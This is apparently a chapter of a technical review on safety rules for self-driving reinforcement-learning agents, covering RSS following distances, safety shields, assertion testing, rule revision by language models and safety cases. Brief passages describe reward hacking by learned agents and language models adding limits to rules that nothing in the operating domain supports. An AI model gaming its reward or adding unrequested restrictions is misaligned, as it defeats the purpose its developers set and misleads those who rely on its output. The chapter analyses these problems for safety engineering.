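A safety engineer could read this rule and spot its main weakness. Ten metres is only a 0.4-second gap at 90 km/h, so on a motorway the rule would apply far too late. The engineer would be less likely to notice a mistake in the check itself, because somebody else wrote the code for `front_vehicle_closer_than`. That code determines, for instance, whether a car in the next lane counts as in front.

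The rule changes the limits within which Apollo plans, rather than replacing a single command as the highway shields do, and the planner still has to find a safe path. The language also offers other responses, such as asking the user for approval. That suits bank transfers better than driving, because a car at 90 km/h travels 25 metres for every second it waits for an answer.

The driving test used eight scenarios in which Apollo had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey, for example by entering a junction on a red light. The car complied every time with the rules that Wang and colleagues describe as manual. They adapted both these rules and the scenarios from FixDrive, an earlier system for automatically repairing driving behaviour. The result shows that the notation can be used to express and apply rules that fit known problems, but it is weak evidence about new ones.

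Rules written by a language model did worse. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the laws without example scenarios from the dataset, and its rules prevented the problem in five of the eight scenarios. Two of the failures were in traffic-light scenarios, where the rule didn't specify the correct behaviour. In the third, the model applied a 30 km/h limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane.

The model's collision rule is one of the successes, but it would worry a safety engineer because it makes the car stop suddenly whenever it detects an obstacle within five metres, which could cause a crash with the car behind. OpenAI's newer models may write better rules, but this example is a good reason to have a person review them. The paper reports that checking rules delays other kinds of agent by a few milliseconds, but it gives no separate figure for driving.

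### Uncertain observations

The highway shields treat every measurement as exact. But if a radar reports a gap of 31 metres when the minimum is 30, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 metres, there is about a 31% chance that the car is too close.

Probabilistic logic shields take this uncertainty into account. Wen-Chi Yang, who developed the method with three colleagues, explains it in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023). Her example is a car at a junction whose sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle in front, 20% on the left and 50% on the right. The shield's three rules set the probability of a crash at 0.9 for accelerating towards an obstacle and 0.4 for turning left or right towards one.

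Accelerating therefore has a crash probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves a 0.28 chance of staying safe. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by that action's chance of safety, then divides by the average safety of the agent's original choices (0.592 here), so that the new probabilities add up to one:

| Action | Agent's probability | Chance of safety | New probability |
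|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The overall risk of a crash falls from 41% to 24%. The new behaviour is safer, as Yang says, but the car still accelerates about a quarter of the time, probably towards an obstacle. A team that wanted a firm limit could forbid any action with less than, say, a 90% chance of safety, which would leave only doing nothing, braking and turning left.

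The example also shows how much the scores depend on the rules. "Do nothing" gets a perfect score because no rule covers driving towards an obstacle at constant speed.

Yang and her colleagues tested the method on Atari games, including a driving game. They report that it was safer and earned more reward than an ordinary shield, which has to class every action as entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Real traffic would be a much harder test, because somebody would have to supply realistic crash probabilities.

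### Late observations

Observations can also arrive late. Suppose the shield's information about the vehicle ahead is half a second old and shows both cars at 25 m/s with a gap of 80 metres, which seems to satisfy the 78-metre rule. If the vehicle ahead has been braking at 8 m/s² since then, it is now travelling at 21 m/s. The gap has shrunk to 79 metres, and the RSS distance has grown to about 90 metres.

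A shield can handle the delay by considering every situation that could have developed since the last observation and allowing only actions that are safe in all of them. If the shield's own car is known to have held a steady speed during the half-second delay, the observed gap must be about 91 metres. Adding the delay to the RSS response time is simpler, but it raises the required gap to about 99 metres because the formula then allows for the car having accelerated during the delay.

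In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* at Graz University of Technology, Cano Córdoba (2025) develops shields of this kind that remain valid when observations arrive late. The method treats the problem as a game between the car and its surroundings, in which the shield must have a winning move even when its observations are out of date. Cano Córdoba tested the shields in the CARLA simulator and also built probabilistic shields for an automated parking service, where the main danger is hitting a pedestrian. These are simulations, so a team would still have to measure the longest delay in its own vehicle and design for it.

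### Designed-in rules at Aurora

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has described a design that puts the rules inside the decision process. In the company's account, *AI Alignment*, Drew Bagnell (2024) writes that the software proposes many possible manoeuvres, ranks them, starts to follow the best one, and repeats this many times per second. This account is the only evidence for the design here, and it contains no crash or violation rates.

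The software applies rules at two points. It first proposes only manoeuvres that a truck can physically carry out. It then ranks them using what Bagnell calls invariants, such as not leaving the roadway and not avoiding one collision by causing another. He says many of these rules cover rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way up a motorway, for which the company has few or no recordings of good human driving.

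Aurora uses learning for most of the rest. It trains the ranking on expert driving so that the manoeuvres human drivers chose rank highest, and people add judgements on simulated situations that experts seldom meet. Bagnell justifies this division by saying that fixed rules alone would make the truck drive "robotically" and be harder for others to predict.

He also points out that any shield depends on reliable perception. A rule against leaving the roadway, for example, only works if the software can reliably locate the roadway. A network that turns camera images directly into steering may not represent the roadway in a form that a rule can use, so a team that wanted to shield it would need a separate perception system.

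### Too restrictive or unproven?

The main objection to shields is that one designed for the worst possible behavior from every other road user may hardly let the car move. Less pessimistic assumptions allow more movement, but the car's safety then depends on those assumptions being right.

An online essay, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, defends the general approach. It proposes letting an AI system drive while simpler, provable code restricts it to actions that RSS allows. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich replied that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the car would need to detect unfamiliar situations perfectly. Another reader pointed out that a slippery road or a misread road layout could invalidate the proof even if every sensor worked. The essay's author answered that the claim was only that the car won't cause an accident if the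 assumptions hold, and added "[Modulo Assumptions]" to the title.

The highway results are encouraging because the rules restricted the agent only slightly. The Bergamo "go safe" rule reduced the distance the base agent covered by about 8%, and the better Karlsruhe shield caused no loss of performance in ordinary traffic. However, both teams used exact measurements that arrived promptly, and allowing for half a second of delay can add more than 20 metres to the required gap. Worst-case assumptions are also less restrictive on a highway than in a town, where a shield that assumed any pedestrian might step off the kerb could force the car to crawl.

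The lack of proof is the more serious problem. The Karlsruhe proof covers one other vehicle, either ahead or behind. Its fallback is to brake if the vehicle is ahead and accelerate if it is behind, so it has no proved response for a car caught between two others. The Bergamo enforcer handles three lanes but has no proof that it prevents collisions, and it changed nearly half of the agents' actions in that setting. A shield that intervenes that often determines much of the driving, so its rules need as much scrutiny as the agent.

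Dietterich suggested stating the assumptions openly and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce them. A car can also check some of them as it drives. The better Karlsruhe shield normally does this by comparing the traffic with the model used in the proof. But the simulator departed from the model so often that the check would have switched the shield off in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the check to cover only the most safety-critical conditions.

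## Testing agents against the rules and revising the rules

An automatic test of a safety rule has four parts. The scenario sets up the road and the other vehicles. The assertion is the rule, written as a condition that a program can check against the drive. The program then calculates the margin, called the rule's robustness. The verdict is a pass or a fail, depending on the margin's sign.

A motorway test checks G (d ≥ D), with D from the RSS formula and the values that gave 78 metres. Both cars travel at 25 m/s, 80 metres apart, so the margin starts at +2 metres. The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² until it slows to 20 m/s. The agent holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 4 m/s². After that first second, the gap is 76.6 metres, but D has risen to 92.1 metres because the car ahead is slower. The margin is now −15.5 metres, so the agent fails the test.

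But a one-second delay followed by braking at 4 m/s² is exactly the response that RSS requires, so the agent isn't what needs fixing.

### Assertions from the UK Highway Code

Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, worked out a procedure for deriving assertions from the Highway Code, which addresses human drivers:

1. Take one clause of a rule. Covering a whole rule can easily take five to ten assertions.
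2. Turn the clause into a question that an outside observer could answer by measurement.
3. Write the question as a logical condition, keeping close to the original wording.
4. Have people review the logic, which the researchers consider the only practical way to check it.

Assertions can be divided into four types by when their condition must hold. An invariant, such as the following-distance rule, must hold throughout the drive. An execution condition must hold at a particular moment, such as when the car crosses the centre line. A pre-condition must hold before that moment (the indicator was on for the previous five seconds), and a post-condition must hold after it (a car that signalled for an exit took it). Each assertion also needs a statement of where it applies. Otherwise, a check for smooth braking will fail whenever the car has to accelerate, and someone will have to sort out the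 nuisance failures.

One clause of Rule 163 tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. The Code gives no distance for this, so Harper and colleagues used the stopping distances it lists elsewhere for human drivers. They fitted a formula to that table, with v in miles per hour and the answer in metres:

0.300v + 0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²

The first term is the distance the car covers while the driver reacts, and the rest is the braking distance. At 25 m/s (56 mph) the total is about 63 metres, which is between the 50 metres given by the two-second rule and the 78 metres given by RSS.

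The timing in this assertion also doesn't match the researchers' question, which concerns the moment the car begins to cross the centre line. Their written condition applies whenever the car overlaps that line, including when it moves back into its lane. At 25 mph, a car would fail the written condition if it returned to its lane less than about 17 metres beyond the vehicle it had passed.

Some clauses can't become tests of this kind. Rule 163 also tells drivers to use their mirrors and glance into the blind spot. The car's position and speed don't show whether the agent checked the blind spot before it decided to move, so the agent would have to report what it perceived. Harper and colleagues knew of no standard for such reports and left these "cognitive" rules to future work.

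### One overtake, three verdicts

Rule 162 requires the road to be "sufficiently clear ahead" before a driver overtakes. To turn this into a number, Harper and colleagues modelled the whole manoeuvre, from pulling out to moving back in, and calculated how far away an oncoming vehicle must be at the start. That distance depends on driving style, because a driver who pulls out late and moves back in early needs less road, so they defined relaxed, nominal and aggressive styles.

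They tested the assertion in CARLA with a car that followed a preset path around a parked vehicle at 25 mph. An oncoming vehicle, also at 25 mph, started from a different place in each of three runs:

| Run | Distance to oncoming vehicle | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76.43 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss | 58.33 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Collision | 35.63 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

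The car drove in roughly the nominal style each time, and the verdicts in the nominal column are sensible. But a tester who treats the car as a black box doesn't know which style it intended. Assuming an aggressive style would pass a run in which the two vehicles came within a metre of each other. A tester who cautiously assumes a relaxed style would fail even the safe run. This is only a demonstration, with three runs on a straight road and no learned agent, but it shows that a checker may need to know the car's plan as well as its movements.

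A second demonstration used dashcam-style video of a human driver who had to abandon an overtake when an oncoming car emerged from a dip. Software estimated the distances from the images and assumed everyone was travelling at the speed limit. About six seconds into the overtake, three of the four assertions changed from pass to fail, then went back to pass for a few frames because of light rain and the small image of the oncoming car. A runtime monitor that acted on each frame separately would have cancelled its warning while a car was approaching head-on.

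### When a test fails

A failed test can mean that the agent, the rule, the simulator or the scenario is wrong. The motorway test could fail for any of these reasons:

- **The agent.** It waits two and a half seconds before braking. The developer needs to find out why and probably retrain it.
- **The rule.** The agent responds correctly, but "always" allows no time for a response. The rule should instead require the RSS response whenever the gap is too short, and a separate assertion should cover collisions.
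- **The simulator.** The agent commands 4 m/s² of braking after one second, but the simulated car slows at only 2 m/s² because somebody left the road friction set for ice.
- **The scenario.** A typing error starts the cars 40 metres apart instead of 80, so the agent is 38 metres short before it makes a decision.

Safety engineers and AI developers need to interpret test results together. The developer can see when the agent sent the brake command, while the safety engineer knows whether a one-second delay is acceptable. A map like the one in the Munich framework can help them see whether failures cluster in one place.

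Simulator faults can also hide failures. Nouri's doctoral thesis, *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (2026), explains that each test environment treats the parts it isn't testing as ideal. The simulator esmini, for example, assumes perfect perception, so an agent that keeps a good gap there has shown that it can plan, but not that it can measure the gap. Engineers can check such assumptions on a closed track, for instance by comparing the real car's braking with the simulated car's.

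In *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025) describes the sorting in industrial testing. Verification staff first group the failures and assign them to people, and developers then investigate further, which may lead to a change to the system or the tests. Hollander founded Foretellix, which sells verification tools, so he has a commercial interest in companies testing more, but his practical advice is still useful. He recommends making each simulation repeatable, with precise timing and a fixed random seed, so that an engineer can rerun a failure with one detail changed. In the motorway test, correcting the friction and rerunning the same drive would quickly show whether the simulator caused the failure.

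He also warns against testing only inside the ODD. If the agent fails when it starts to snow, the team shouldn't discard the scenario just because the ODD excludes snow, since the car still has to respond when the weather changes.

### Specification bugs

An agent can pass every test and still be dangerous if the rules contain a specification bug, which Hollander defines as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". For example, the agent that repeatedly tailgates for seven seconds and then drops back for a moment obeys the rule with a grace period but defeats the rule's purpose.

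His main example is a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk. He suggests that probably nobody had thought a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. The robot would not have violated a rule about speed or clearance from moving objects.

Hollander argues that these bugs are especially common in systems that learn to drive by imitation, because such projects often start with almost no specification beyond driving like a good human, only more safely. The scenarios and checks that engineers then add one at a time become the specification. He has no data on how common the bugs are, but his reasoning is plausible, since a team that adds a rule after each incident will have no rule for the next kind of incident.

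A test based on a faulty rule can't reveal the fault. Hollander recommends mixing many sources of risk at random, such as weather, road layout, equipment faults and the behaviour of other drivers, and looking for early signs of danger as well as collisions. To check a rule on following distance, a team could search for drives in which the agent complies with the rule but has very little time left before a collision. When the team finds a bug, it should look for others of the same kind. A team that found the robot problem might ask whether its cars could also cause harm by stopping, for example across a fire station's exit.

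He also claims that repeatedly finding bugs and penalising the agent for them can mostly cure simple reward hacking, because the penalties will often generalise to similar shortcuts. He argues for this but gives no experimental evidence. He excludes deliberate deception by an AI system from the claim.

### What to record when a rule or model changes

Suppose new brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the old ones. The safety engineer raises the response time in the RSS formula from 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, and the required gap at 25 m/s grows from 78 to 86 metres. A useful record of that change would contain:

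| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Rule 4 replaces rule 3, with a response time of 1.2 s |
| Reason | Track tests measured an extra brake delay of 0.2 s |
| Affected tests | All following, cut-in and stationary-vehicle tests, and the tests of the shield |
| Retraining | Needed, because the agent learned to keep about 80 m and the rule now requires 86 m |
| Approval | The safety engineer and developer who agreed, the date, and the safety-case claims they reviewed |

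Without the fourth entry, the team might update the shield and forget to retrain the agent.

Each new model also needs a record of its training data, reward function, simulator version and the version of the rules used in training, even if no rule has changed. As Nouri explains, ISO 26262 requires engineers to begin each round of changes with an impact analysis that identifies which documents and parts of the vehicle are affected. This is difficult for an end-to-end network, because nobody can trace how one part of it influences another. Retraining it on more cut-ins might alter how it follows a lorry, so it is safest to assume that the change affects every test.

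Hollander reaches the same conclusion from experience with conventional systems and wants full verification for each new version and each new ODD. He points to the Ariane 5 rocket, which he says exploded because it reused an earlier design. He also recommends storing test scenarios under version control, with comments, even when a language model helped write them. Storing only the prompt isn't enough, since the same prompt might produce a different scenario next time.

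### Safety and software teams that work apart

These records take time, and software companies like to release updates quickly. In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on this conflict in DevOps, a way of working in which a team continually develops, releases and monitors software. They extracted 319 studies, added safety reports from companies, and sorted the problems they found into 11 groups.

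The first group of problems comes from separating safety work from software work. Safety specialists have traditionally worked independently of the designers, with little involvement from the development team. According to the review, this leads to conflict, misalignment and late releases, particularly in teams that work in short cycles.

The main remedy in the literature is SafeScrum, which adapts Scrum, a common method of organising software work. It adds a "Quality Assurer" to the development team, someone with safety knowledge who makes sure the team completes its safety plan and quality checks. Nouri and colleagues suggest that daily meetings would let safety engineers and developers correct misunderstandings sooner, and that training could spread safety knowledge through the team. The independent safety assessor stays outside the team. A safety engineer who helps write the following-distance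 rule can therefore work in the development team, but somebody else should judge whether the finished vehicle is safe.

Teams usually agree on requirements before they start building and avoid later changes because they expect them to be expensive. One estimate in the review is that updating a safety case after a single bug fix can take up to two weeks. Proposed remedies include linking each requirement to the designs, tests and field data that depend on it, so that software can list what a change affects. Ike, a developer of automated driving, reported that changing a value in a requirement automatically triggered a test of the software against the new value. After the brake change, a test like this would show the team within hours how often the current agent breaks the 86-metre rule.

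The review is a good catalogue of problems matched with solutions that other publications propose, but it can't show which solutions work. It doesn't measure whether teams with a Quality Assurer release safer cars or release them sooner. Part of the finding about separate workflows comes from a position paper. Nouri and colleagues found few peer-reviewed studies on the subject and say the less formal sources may need validation.

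### Retraining after a failed check

In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) tried out a complete cycle of testing and retraining, with the work divided between regulators and designers. Regulators write the safety rules in STL, collect recorded runs of the agent and use software to check the runs against the rules. Designers then use the results to change the reward function and retrain the agent. The regulators don't need access to the agent's network.

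They applied it to an RL agent that plays the racing game Mario Kart and to a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, in a simulated room with obstacles. For each rule they checked 100 runs before retraining and 100 after. The worst margin is the lowest robustness in any run:

| Rule | Passed before | Passed after | Worst margin before | Worst margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
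| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Kart: finish the lap in time | 86% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal in time | 18% | 54% | −1.65 | −0.88 |
| Robot: don't linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.23 |

The agents complied with all six rules more often, but for three of them the worst run was as bad as before. The total margin for staying on the track rose from −1,740 to 80, but a safety engineer who saw only that total would not know that one run still had a margin of −19.

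The two roles were most useful when rules conflicted. The designers wanted to add a penalty for speeding, but the existing reward penalised slow laps. The regulators asked them to put safety first, so the designers reduced the lap-time penalty. The kart still finished in time more often than before, perhaps because it spent less time off the track.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules. Sanano and colleagues describe the original robot agent as not well trained. They had trained it for 500 episodes, then trained it for a few hundred more with the new reward. More training with the old reward might also have helped, but they didn't test that. They ran one cycle per task. The track had no other vehicles, so the experiment couldn't test following distance.

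Some of the rules have problems. The track rule has the same form as the cut-in rule with a grace period, so a kart that cut across the dirt at every corner would comply if it always returned to the track within 60 steps. The printed formula for the obstacle rule has the letter X where the required distance should be, so another team couldn't repeat the check. Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit rules about events that rarely appear in the recordings, such as emergency braking by the car ahead.

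### Language models that revise rules

*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to revise rules automatically instead of retraining agents. Its "operational rules" predict whether the system will meet a fixed safety requirement in a given situation. For instance, if the requirement is to stay in lane, a rule might predict that the car will do so below a certain speed. If the rule predicts a pass but the simulated car fails, the rule needs revising.

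For each wrong prediction, the software looks for the smallest change to the situation that would make the prediction right. It gives both situations to a language model, which proposes a revised rule in a restricted grammar. The software then checks that the revision reduces wrong predictions, doesn't contradict other rules and doesn't break any that worked.

The team tested this on 198 simulated runs of a lane-keeping system. The original rule, which an earlier automatic method had produced, was wrong about 27 of them. Each of the eight language model versions the team tried produced a revised rule with no wrong predictions.

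That result is weaker than it looks, because the team scored the new rules on the same 198 runs that had guided the revisions. A rule can also avoid errors by making fewer predictions. Under the paper's definitions, a rule that doesn't apply to a situation is inconclusive rather than wrong, so a rule that never applied would have no inconsistencies.

The models differed much more on other measures. Experts scored each revised rule from 0 to 1 on validity (whether it stayed within the ODD and the available data), how small the changes were, and how well the model explained them. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 1.0 for validity and 0.9 for small changes, but only 0.5 for its explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.2 for validity and 0.0 for small changes but 1.0 for its explanation, so a reviewer who relied on the explanations would have preferred the rule that scored lower on the other two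 measures.

There were simpler failures as well. One DeepSeek model put an extra pair of brackets around its rule, which broke the required format. Some models added limits that nothing in the ODD supported, such as changing "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8". The extra limit looks cautious, but it might exclude situations that the car handles well. (The paper names the Gemini models as version 1.5 in one place and 2.5 in another, so a reader can't be sure which ones the team tested.)

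An example in the paper shows why a safety engineer has to stay involved. A rule predicts that the car will pass a test when it is moving and the vehicle ahead is less than 5 units away. The car fails at 4.2 units and passes at 4.0, so the language model changes the limit to 4.1. The revised rule fits both runs but still treats being close to the vehicle ahead as a condition for safety. At the example's speed of 8 units per second, assuming the units match, the gap is only about half a second.

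### Changing the rule until the agent passes

A team under pressure to release can make a failing agent pass by editing the rule. For example, an agent that keeps a steady 60-metre gap at 25 m/s fails when the rule requires 78 metres. If someone changes the car's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s², the required gap drops to 48 metres and the same agent passes.

The agent's car has the same brakes as before. If it can really brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the RSS worst case still ends in a crash. The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the agent's car accelerates for a second before braking and hits it at about 12 m/s (43 km/h).

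Loosening a rule after a failed test can be legitimate if the justification comes from somewhere other than that test. Allowing the agent one second to respond also turns a fail into a pass, but the RSS proof already assumes that second. The braking change would be acceptable if track tests with worn tyres, a full load and a wet surface showed that the car always achieves 6 m/s².

Gaaloul and colleagues provide some protection by keeping the safety requirement and the ODD fixed and logging the changes in each revision. They describe a revised rule as a hypothesis, not permission to widen the limits of safe operation. They accept that their checks don't guarantee safety, and they plan to search for new situations that break a revised rule instead of relying on the stored runs. Sanano and colleagues use a different safeguard. They put regulators in charge of the rules and designers in charge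 of the agent, so the designers can't change the rules used to test it. The regulators may still adjust the rules between cycles without having to give a reason.

A team could add two checks that take little effort. First, it could apply the old and new versions of a rule to the same drives and have the safety engineer look at every drive that changes from fail to pass. Second, it could keep a set of drives that safety engineers have watched and judged dangerous. The team should reject any revised rule that passes one of these drives, however well the agent now scores.

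## How shared rules support a safety case

A team that refuses to weaken a rule still has to explain, in its safety case, why the rule it kept is good enough.

### A safety case for the following distance

Suppose a company wants to run its driving agent on dry motorways in daylight at up to 90 km/h (25 m/s). The top claim in one part of its safety case might be "The car keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead throughout its ODD."

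The context defines the ODD as the roads, conditions and speeds just given, and a safe gap as one that lets the car stop without hitting the vehicle ahead. It defines the rule as the RSS formula with the first set of values, which requires a gap of 78 metres when both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, and the response that RSS prescribes when the gap is too short.

Four subclaims support the top claim:

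| Subclaim | Evidence | An objection to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is adequate | Hazard analysis, the RSS proof, braking tests with worn tyres and a full load | The vehicle ahead might stop faster than its brakes allow |
| The agent obeys the rule | Violation counts from simulated drives, checked against track tests | The simulated radar makes no errors |
| The runtime check works | Tests with deliberate faults, the shield's log of interventions | The agent and the shield rely on the same radar |
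| The car stays within its ODD | Tests of how it detects rain and what it does next | A shower can start ten kilometres from the next exit |

Safety engineers can supply most of the evidence for the first subclaim and developers can supply most of it for the second, so neither group can complete the argument alone.

The second and third subclaims partly back each other up. If the agent chooses an unsafe gap four times an hour and the shield's check misses one mistake in a thousand, an unsafe choice gets through about once in 250 hours, or 22,500 kilometres at 90 km/h. But this calculation holds only if the two failures are independent. If the radar overestimates the gap, that one error may cause the agent to drive too close and the shield to allow it.

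### What a perfect test record leaves open

Suppose the developers run 10,000 simulated drives in which the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s², and the agent passes every one. This is good evidence that the agent obeys the rule in drives like these, but little evidence that the rule is adequate, because the rule determines what counts as a pass.

Suppose the vehicle ahead runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly. The agent, 78 metres behind, holds its speed for one second, then brakes at 4 m/s², as the rule requires, and hits the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The RSS proof doesn't cover this crash because it assumes that the vehicle ahead never slows faster than 8 m/s².

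Testing for collisions as well as rule violations would reveal the problem, but only if the tests included a pile-up. The team might still keep the rule, because allowing for an instant stop by the vehicle ahead would require a gap of 117 metres. To justify keeping it, the team would need crash data on how often vehicles stop instantly, and someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk.

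### How much 100 kilometres can show

Even for the second subclaim, a clean record may be weaker evidence than it looks. If collisions occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is

e^(−λd)

For d = 100, this probability is 5% when λ is about 0.03, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. An agent that averaged three collisions per 100 km would therefore still have a 5% chance of driving 100 km without one. So 100 km without a collision shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no higher than about three per 100 km. One collision in that distance would raise the limit to about 4.7 per 100 km.

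Doubling the distance halves the limit. The company would need about 300 million collision-free kilometres to support a claim of at most one collision per 100 million kilometres. A hundred cars driving at 90 km/h for twelve hours a day would take more than seven years to cover that distance.

The two assumptions can easily fail. A hundred laps of the same empty kilometre aren't a hundred independent tests, and a rate measured in light traffic may not hold during rush hour. Retraining the agent can also change the rate, so the team can't simply add the new model's kilometres to the old one's.

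Violations can provide more information because they are usually more common than collisions. If the gap is too short 50 times in 10,000 km, the true average for that distance is probably between 37 and 66, under the same assumptions. The team can then tell whether a new model is much better or worse without waiting for crashes. But this figure only matters for safety if a short gap makes a collision more likely, so the argument still depends on the first subclaim.

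### AMLAS-RL, from requirement to deployment

A safety case also needs evidence about how the developers produced the agent. AMLAS is a University of York method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to RL as AMLAS-RL and tries it on a small simulated vehicle that has to deliver goods while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones.

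The first stage, scoping, takes the system's safety requirements and descriptions of the vehicle and its surroundings from the wider system safety process, and turns them into a list of requirements for the learned component. In at least 60% of missions, the delivery vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out. It must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and it may collide with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

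The second stage turns these into requirements that the RL engineers can use. An object detector might need a new requirement, such as a limit on missed pedestrians. The delivery vehicle needs no new ones because its RL controller has complete control and the original requirements already describe how the vehicle should behave.

Imrie and colleagues suggest finding problem requirements by asking which ones the engineers would have trouble encoding in the reward function. In their example, they flag the limits on unsafe zones and collisions for the RL team because both can conflict with reaching the goal. The shortest route, for instance, may run through an unsafe zone. The team then knows about the trade-off before it designs a reward. Engineers would flag a following-distance rule too, because keeping a longer gap can slow the car's progress.

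The third stage covers data. In ordinary AMLAS it produces datasets, but an RL agent generates its own data as it trains, so in AMLAS-RL this stage produces three plans instead. The developers receive the training plan and the internal test plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see while they build the agent, so they can't tune it to the final tests. For a motorway agent, the developers might test random starting gaps, while the verification team prepares tests in which another vehicle cuts in and leaves a gap of only 40 metres.

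In the fourth stage, the developers write the reward function, train one or more models and run the internal tests. They pass the best model to the verification team and keep a log of their design choices, including the reward. In the fifth stage, the verification team tests the model. For the delivery vehicle, the team ran 500 random trials and 250 that started close to the obstacle. It also used data from 5,000 further trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, which a model checker analysed.

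| Measure | Required | Internal tests | Random trials | Starts near obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed to meet two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to the third stage to reconsider the plans. The agent would have been approved on the internal tests alone, so the separate verification plan was needed to find these failures.

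The passes in the table are less convincing than they look. The internal result of 60.2% comes from 1,000 trials, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 63%. The requirement on unsafe zones limits each mission to 20 time steps, but the test result is an average of 16, which could include many missions that went over the limit.

The printed formulas also contain mistakes. The success formula requires a probability of at least 60% for state 2, which means the vehicle has collided, instead of state 3, which means it has reached its goal. As written, the vehicle would have to crash in most of its missions to succeed. The reward formula subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle a bonus for crashing. These are probably misprints, because the results make sense, but a safety case containing them would need correcting before anyone approved it.

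In the sixth stage, the team puts the model into the complete system, runs realistic operational scenarios, and records the results and the sequence of events that led to each failure. The delivery vehicle didn't reach this stage, so Imrie and colleagues describe only what would happen. If the log contained dangerous actions, for example, the team might add a shield. It would also look for reward hacking, such as a vehicle that has learned to make every delivery in reverse.

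### From the learned component to the whole vehicle

AMLAS-RL assumes that its input requirements are correct, so it mainly supports the second subclaim. SACE, the York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, covers the earlier work at the whole-vehicle level and refers to AMLAS for the learned components.

SACE includes a reusable safety case pattern that divides the top claim into one claim about the vehicle inside its defined operating context and another about the vehicle outside it. To support the first claim, the engineers argue that they have found the hazardous scenarios, that their "safe operating concept" would control them, and that the design satisfies this concept. The following-distance rule would be part of the safe operating concept.

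The pattern also marks where the engineers need an additional argument for trusting a document. For instance, if they attach a list of hazardous scenarios, they also have to explain why the list is sufficiently complete. An assessor should ask about the pile-up when reviewing that explanation.

At the lower levels of the safety case, each requirement needs direct evidence, more detailed requirements at the next level down, or both. A track test could directly support "keep a safe gap" for the whole vehicle, while radar tests would support the more detailed requirement on measuring the gap. At each level, the engineers have to consider what new failures the design might introduce.

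SACE assumes that the company already has an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", and it covers only work done before deployment. A company that followed it would still need a process for updating its safety case when cars on the road started reporting violations.

### Objections as part of the argument

The objections in the table above correspond to defeaters in Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false. The approach encourages engineers to look for defeaters, and they must answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. This should help to counter confirmation bias, since a team that wants to release its car will naturally look for evidence that the car is safe.

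*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) builds a detailed template on Assurance 2.0. The template replaces the top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with the more testable claim that it meets all its requirements. This replacement needs a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. Similarly, showing that an agent obeys its rule doesn't show that the rule is adequate, so test results alone don't justify the top claim.

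The template then divides the argument three times:

1. By phase, into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment.
2. By activity within each phase, such as test planning or incident handling, which gives 15 activities in all.
3. By six factors adapted from manufacturing quality control, which are people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

"Materials" here includes datasets and requirements. Measurement applies to each of the other five factors, so each activity has ten parts, and a full safety case has at least 150. Chen and colleagues provide 15 spreadsheets to organise the safety case and plan software that will draw the diagrams.

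They filled in part of the template for AV2.0, a driving system from Wayve that uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. One of them works at Wayve. The evidence listed for the testing staff is their CVs and a report on whether they are suitably qualified and experienced. Other entries include requirement reviews, change logs and audit reports.

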